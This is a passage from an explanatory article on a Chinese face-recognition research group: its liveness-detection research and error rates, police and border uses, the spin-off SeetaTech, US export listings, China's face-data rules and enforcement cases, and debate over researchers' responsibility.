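Public collections contain far more live faces than fakes. In *Generalized Face Liveness Detection via De-fake Face Generator*, Long, Zhang and Shan (2024) first tried adding 130,000 live faces to the training data of existing methods. SSDG's mean error barely changed, from 11.29% to 11.06%, rising on two datasets and falling on the other two. The error of SA-FAS, a 2023 method from outside the group, rose from 7.83% to 24.45%. This result is hard to reconcile with the premise that live faces differ little between datasets, because if that were true, the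 extra faces should have done no harm.

The group's solution was to train an image generator on live faces alone. The generator adds noise to an incoming picture, which hides the traces of a print or screen, and then removes the noise to produce a realistic face. A recognition network supplies identity features so that the generated face still shows the same person. This works for fakes too, because a photograph gives much the same identity features as the person it shows, which is also why it gets past a face matcher. The generator should leave a live face almost unchanged but make a fake look more real. The detector then receives the original picture and the difference between it and the generated one, which highlights suspicious regions.

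Adding more noise removes more of the fake traces but also more of the original face. Of the five settings the group tried, 800 out of 1,000 noise steps worked best, with a mean HTER of 6.82% in the leave-one-out test. Using only the original picture gave 9.68%, and using only the difference gave 20.63%. The method helped most when training data were scarce. With only MSU-MFSD and Idiap for training, the new detector had an HTER of 7.33% on CASIA-FASD, compared with 20.56% for SSDG.

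A detector also has to learn new attacks after installation, and privacy rules may forbid its operator to keep the old training faces. A network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*, start from CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text. They add a small set of adjustable inputs for each new dataset and penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier ones. For each earlier dataset, the penalty is

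½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after training on that dataset, and Fᵢ estimates how much the results there depend on it. The sum leaves out weights that were never in the top half by importance, so these can change freely.

After training on the four datasets one by one, this detector has a mean HTER of 2.1% on them. When it is trained on three and tested on the fourth, the mean is 7.3%, about 3.5 times as high, even though all four datasets contain the same main kinds of attack, prints and replays.

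### Letting the detector abstain

Most detectors classify every picture, often with a reported probability close to 1 even when the picture is unlike anything in the training data. Long, Zhang and Shan (2024), in *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing*, built one that can decline to answer. It models live faces, prints and replays as three Gaussian distributions, which are clouds of feature vectors with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ that describes their spread in each direction. The distance of a feature vector z from a cloud is

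(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the cloud is wide. The confidence score is the negative of the distance to the nearest cloud, so a picture far from all three gets a low score. If the score is below a threshold, the system gives an alert instead of an answer, and a person should review the picture.

The group trained this detector on the four datasets from the leave-one-out test and tested it on four others. The table shows the HTER in per cent on the pictures left after removing those with the lowest confidence.

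| Test dataset | Attacks | None set aside | 30% set aside | 50% set aside | 70% set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKBU-MARs | 3D masks | 23.82 | 18.66 | 15.60 | 14.52 |
| ROSE-Youtu | Prints, replays, paper masks | 14.88 | 8.94 | 3.91 | 1.37 |
| SiW | Prints, replays | 7.77 | 6.43 | 2.61 | 1.12 |
| WMCA | Prints, replays, masks | 17.96 | 16.92 | 13.13 | 4.71 |
| Mean | | 16.11 | 12.74 | 8.81 | 5.43 |

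Setting aside half the pictures for human review cuts the mean error by almost half. That review might be possible at a staffed gate but not when people unlock their phones. The table leaves out any mistakes the reviewers would make.

A bigger problem is that the group set a separate threshold for each test dataset after computing the confidence of all its pictures, because a fixed threshold could have rejected every picture in some datasets. A working system needs a threshold before the pictures arrive, so its gain could be much smaller, or it could send nearly everyone to review.

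An ordinary ResNet-18 can also set pictures aside when it gives a low probability to its own answer. With half the pictures set aside, its mean error was 15.35%, compared with 8.81% for the new detector. On the 3D masks, however, the ordinary network did better at every setting. With 70% set aside, its error was 9.80%, compared with 14.52% for the new detector. The new confidence score therefore seems to help more with unfamiliar recording conditions than with an unfamiliar attack.

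On some datasets, including WMCA, live faces got lower confidence scores than fakes. Part of WMCA has a plain green background that doesn't occur in the training data, and Long and colleagues suspect that such changes strongly affect live faces. They note that this contradicts the common assumption that live faces look alike across domains, which is also the premise of SSDG. In practice, honest users would go to manual review more often than attackers.

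### Attacks missing from the training data

The leave-one-out test changes the camera and the room, but the attacks are still mostly prints and replays, and good results in it do not carry over to masks. GAC-FAS, a 2024 method from outside the group, had a mean HTER of 6.52% in the leave-one-out test, slightly better than the group's generator method. On the 3D masks of HKBU-MARs, its error was 33.73%, according to Long and colleagues. SSDG had 11.29% in the leave-one-out test and 25.37% on the masks. An ordinary ResNet-18 with no domain generalization did better than both on the masks, with 22.79%.

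These mask results vary between experiments. SSAN, another method the group tested, had an error of 29.88% on HKBU-MARs in the confidence paper and 22.12% in the generator paper. The two papers used different software to align the faces, which may explain part of the gap. Small differences between methods on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The generator method had an error of 17.98% on the masks and 35.44% on WFFD, a dataset of wax figures, where its AUC was 67.23%. It beat the three methods Long and colleagues compared it with, and they conclude that it performs well against unknown attacks, but an error of 35% is closer to guessing than to zero. Li and colleagues trained their detector on eight datasets, with WFFD last, and it reached an AUC of 92.89% on the wax figures. The two detectors differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests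 that wax figures are hard mainly when a detector has never seen any.

NIST's evaluation covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and used images that NIST had kept from them. Several developers' algorithms detected prints and replays, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks well, but some other attacks produced high error rates with every algorithm. NIST chose only attacks that were already publicly documented, so the developers could have prepared for all of them. The good results on silicone masks are therefore no evidence that the same software would detect a new kind of mask. The evaluation left out infrared and 3D cameras and systems that require the user to perform an action, so it does not show what a detector with better hardware could achieve.

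SeetaFace6 checks liveness with two models. One examines the face and the other the whole image, where the edge of a phone or a sheet of paper may be visible. No independent test of this check seems to have been published, and the error rates of the group's research detectors do not apply to it.

An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a manipulated or computer-generated image directly into the software, which is called a digital injection attack. The image need not show any trace of paper, a screen or a mask. The Face Anti-Spoofing Workshop (2025), held in October at the computer-vision conference ICCV, ran a challenge to detect physical and digital attacks with a single system. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Face Security Detection Method via Unified Texture and Semantic Feature*, describe an entry with separate parts for different attacks. For synthetic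 faces, they made artificial pictures that closely resemble the real ones, so that the detector has to learn fine differences in texture. For 3D masks, they used CLIP's features, which capture more of what a picture shows. They then combined the two results. This design suggests that one kind of feature was not enough for both. The group's own detectors have a further gap, since Jia, Long, Li and their colleagues tested them only on physical attacks.

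## Police and border use, SeetaTech and the dispute over surveillance

The clearest evidence that Chinese authorities use the group's work is VIPL's own list of commercial uses of its face technology: the Exit-Entry Administration of the Ministry of Public Security, a provincial public security bureau, a labour and social security bureau, and mobile phones. The ministry runs China's police. Its Exit-Entry Administration handled passports and visas until 2018, when a new National Immigration Administration took over, so this use probably began before then. VIPL does not say which province's police use the technology, or what any of these customers do with it.

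Border control may need only verification, as may a social security bureau that checks who is claiming a pension. A passport office can use identification to search its whole register for one person with passports in two names. Police can use it to search street-camera footage for people on a list, and this is the only one of the four uses that scans everybody who walks past.

An undated profile of Shan Shiguang, entitled *山世光* (his name in Chinese), says that public security departments and Huawei use his team's face recognition technology. It lists conference posts up to 2021. VIPL's biography of him, also entitled *山世光*, gives citation counts from March 2025 and has a very similar sentence about products and systems, but names no users. This change in wording is not evidence that the police stopped using the technology.

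The older profile also lists a 2013 paper, *Adaptive discriminant learning for face recognition*, about recognising people when the system has only one reference picture of each. Passport offices have much the same problem. The researchers tested their method on the American FERET collection and on "a large real-world passport-like face database", whose source is not given in the abstract.

The group's interest in police and border applications goes back at least to CAS-PEAL. Five of the 2008 paper's seven authors had worked at ICT's joint laboratory with the company ISVISION. Gao and colleagues put public security first in their list of expected applications. They photographed people in hats and glasses partly because video surveillance systems can hardly avoid them. According to the paper's biographical notes, its second author, Bo Cao, had designed prototype systems for surveillance and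 border control. The notes do not record whether the prototypes entered service. The paper acknowledges funding from China's natural science foundation and the academy, and does not mention the police.

### SeetaTech

The group founded Beijing Seetatech Technology in August 2016 to commercialise face recognition, a month before it released the SeetaFace engine. In an undated profile, SeetaTech describes itself as a research centre for business customers and offers them "technology, talent, and knowledge services" in face recognition, computer vision and machine learning. Its core members came from VIPL. Shan was chairman and chief technology officer, and Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)* calls him the company's founder. Liu Xin, a former VIPL researcher and first author on the VIPLFaceNet paper, was chief executive.

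Neither profile names a customer or investor, or gives revenue figures. SeetaTech's last major open release, SeetaFace6, dates from 2020, and it is unclear how large the company is now or what it sells. Shan's 2025 biography does not mention SeetaTech, so his current role there is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the police and border authorities on VIPL's list dealt with ICT, SeetaTech or some other company that licensed the technology.

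### Other Chinese suppliers and Xinjiang

Much more is known about some other Chinese companies. Twenty-three police departments used CloudWalk's face recognition system in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *AI facial recognition firm CloudWalk Technology raises $75M in Series B funding*. CloudWalk also worked on "Police Cloud", a programme that uses AI to try to predict crime. Human Rights Watch had called on China to end the programme. Megvii supplies the Chinese government with technology for security and law enforcement, according to KrASIA's *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus*. SenseTime raised $600 million from Alibaba and other investors in 2018. It specialises in analysing faces and images on an enormous scale, according to Fortune's *This Chinese Facial Recognition Surveillance Company Is Now the World's Most Valuable* (2018).

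In October 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Megvii and SenseTime on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The department said the two companies were implicated in the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China.

VIPL's web page, SeetaTech's profile and the two biographies of Shan do not mention Uyghurs or Xinjiang. They therefore provide no evidence that the group or the company took part in surveillance there, but they are too short to rule it out. The phrase "provincial public security bureau" could refer to Xinjiang's bureau, because Xinjiang is a province-level region.

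To show that VIPL's software is used against Uyghurs, one would need to know which police bureau bought it and for what task. It is not enough that VIPL supplies the police and that Chinese police use face recognition against Uyghurs. The conduct of Megvii or SenseTime is not evidence either, since they are separate companies with their own algorithms.

The academy's name can also cause confusion. Senator Blackburn's office describes a police product by ViSystem that compares video with a library of suspects. ViSystem is one of several companies tied to the academy's Institute of Automation, which is separate from ICT.

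Because SeetaFace was released as open source, finding its code in a police product would show that the group's work had contributed to the product, but not that the group had cooperated or even known about it.

### The US export restrictions

ICT itself has been on the US government's Entity List since 16 December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) says that ICT and 20 other organisations were listed for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". Ten of the others belonged to the Cambricon group, an AI chip maker founded by ICT researchers. The notice describes all 21 as major AI chip developers, makers or sellers that belonged to, or had close ties with, government organisations supporting the Chinese military and defence industry. It does not mention face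 recognition in connection with ICT.

The same notice lists another company, Tianjin Tiandi Weiye, for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The American authorities thus had surveillance as a separate ground for listing and did not apply it to ICT. Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce, described the whole package more broadly, saying the department was restricting China's ability to use AI for both "military modernization and human rights abuses", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. His statement does not link either purpose to a particular organisation, so the notice is the better evidence of why ICT was included.

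A listing requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The standard is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from several departments adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. The notice does not give the facts behind ICT's entry.

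Exporters need a licence to send ICT anything covered by the American export regulations, and the authorities review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also applies to some products made outside the United States with American technology. It covers the whole institute, so it would apply to graphics cards for VIPL's neural networks as well as equipment for chip research. SeetaTech is not among the 36 organisations added in the notice.

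The Chinese government rejects such listings in general. It usually says that the United States defines national security too broadly and abuses export controls to hold back Chinese companies.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) explains that Article 26 limits cameras and identification equipment in public places to what public security requires. Anyone who wants to use the images for another purpose, such as marketing, needs the separate consent of the people in them. The law also covers state bodies, but they need not notify people where doing so would impede their official duties.

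More detailed rules followed in June 2025 in the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) reports that the authorities changed the 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the technology too much. The table lists the main duties and their limits.

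| Duty | Limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Tell people who is processing their face data, why, how and for how long | Other laws may waive notice |
| Obtain separate, voluntary consent and let people withdraw it | Applies only where consent is the legal basis for the processing |
| Keep face data on the device and off the internet | Other laws or the person's separate consent may allow transmission |
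| Offer another way to verify identity | Other national rules on identity checks take precedence |
| Install equipment in public spaces only where public security requires it, with clear signs | The measures do not define when equipment is necessary |
| Register with the provincial authorities within 30 working days of reaching 100,000 stored faces | Smaller collections need no registration |

The measures also ban face recognition in places such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets, and require a privacy assessment before any system is used. They contain no general exemption for the police, but they allow equipment in public spaces for the purpose of public security, and other laws can override several of the duties they impose. The police also help to enforce the measures, so a force that breaks them may be supervised by its own ministry. A separate State Council regulation,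 *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), has governed public-security video systems since April 2025.

The measures encourage organisations to verify identity through the national population database and the state's online identity service, so that they collect less facial data themselves. This could protect people from shops and property managers that handle such data carelessly. It would also make more everyday identity checks depend on the state, so it would not help people whose main worry is government surveillance.

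The measures do not apply to processing faces for research and development or for training algorithms within mainland China. The Georgetown University editors of the English translation call this a loophole that allows "apparently unrestricted use". That may be too strong, since the exemption does not cancel duties under the Personal Information Protection Law. Still, a company like SeetaTech, which has not disclosed the source of its 100 million training images, would not have to register them under the measures, though it would have to register the faces of 100 million people if it stored them to identify its customers' visitors.

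### Enforcement up to late 2026

The authorities have punished businesses under these laws. Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) reports that in April 2026 they began a campaign against misuse of personal data, including unnecessary reliance on face recognition. By August they had penalised more than 400 apps and software kits and told over 4,000 to correct their practices, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). These totals cover personal data of all kinds, and the article gives no separate count for cases involving faces.

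In one of two cases published in September 2026, a property company in Chongqing had installed more than ten cameras at its premises and stored over 5,000 face records of customers, according to 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of cases from the Cyberspace Administration. The company used the records to identify customers and match them with estate agents and others for marketing, without properly informing them or getting their separate consent. It received a warning and a fine. HexCode calls this the first published case they have seen that directly involves Article 26, nearly five years after the law took effect. The company held far fewer records than the threshold for registration, so the authorities could not have found it by checking the register.

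In the other case, an amusement park in Gansu province had lockers and entrance gates that worked only by face recognition. Police found that the park had not told visitors it was collecting their face data, did not have sufficient need to collect it and had not secured it, according to 新京报's *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). They penalised the park and supervised the deletion of the face data it had kept without permission.

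In both cases, officials enforced the rules on notice and necessity against businesses. Neither case shows whether the same rules restrain a police force. To establish that, a court or regulator would have to examine a police camera system and decide whether public security required it.

### The responsibility of researchers

Scientists disagree about how far they are responsible for what others do with face recognition. In 2019 four researchers asked the publisher Wiley to retract a paper that had trained algorithms to distinguish Uyghur faces from Korean and Tibetan ones. None of its authors was from VIPL. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 480 researchers in the field, most agreed that research on vulnerable groups, such as refugees or heavily policed minorities, could be ethically questionable even if the people studied had consented. Others saw no problem with such academic studies. One objection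 to relying on consent is that people under heavy surveillance may not feel free to refuse.

CAS-PEAL has a milder version of this problem. The database's privacy label restricts printing the faces, but the paper does not describe what the group told its subjects about later uses. People who agreed to help with research in 2002 may not have expected their help to benefit the police.

The group has also studied ethnicity, though in a different way from the paper that critics asked Wiley to retract. Shan's older profile lists a 2013 paper on adapting a face recognition model to new kinds of images, tested across viewing angles, recording conditions and ethnic groups. The aim was to recognise individuals when the labelled training faces came from a different population. Such work can reduce wrongful matches for groups that are rare in the training data. In a large database, even a low false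 accept rate produces many wrongful matches. An ethnicity classifier, by contrast, can pick out everyone who appears to belong to a minority. However, better recognition of a minority also makes its members easier to track, so whether it helps them depends on who runs the system.

Supporters of the technology point to security and convenience. China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) calls it "security-related tech" but acknowledges growing concern about privacy. Face recognition can expose a traveller with someone else's passport, and VIPL's liveness research can help stop a thief from opening a bank account with a photograph. Outsiders could find the overlap between CAS-PEAL's training and test subjects because the group shared the database, which is an argument for open science. But because the group also released SeetaFace openly, it cannot withdraw the engine from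 a user it disapproves of.

Researchers sometimes argue that they only develop general methods and cannot control their use, a defence that fits the SeetaFace downloads better than VIPL's police and border work. The group presents that work as a success on its web page, and Shan's profile credits his team's technology with good economic and social benefits. Selling to the police is not wrong in itself, and a passport check may be harmless. But a group that knows its customer can ask what the software is for, and could publish at least a general answer.

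Neither biography of Shan mentions privacy, but the 2025 one lists research on detecting and governing the misuse of AI systems, and describes him as deputy director of a national laboratory for the safety of algorithms. It also lists work on recognising the same person across different cameras, even when the person is partly hidden or has changed clothes. A system that does this from body shape or gait could follow someone whose face is never visible. The 2025 measures would not cover such a system, because they apply only to technology that identifies people by their facial features.
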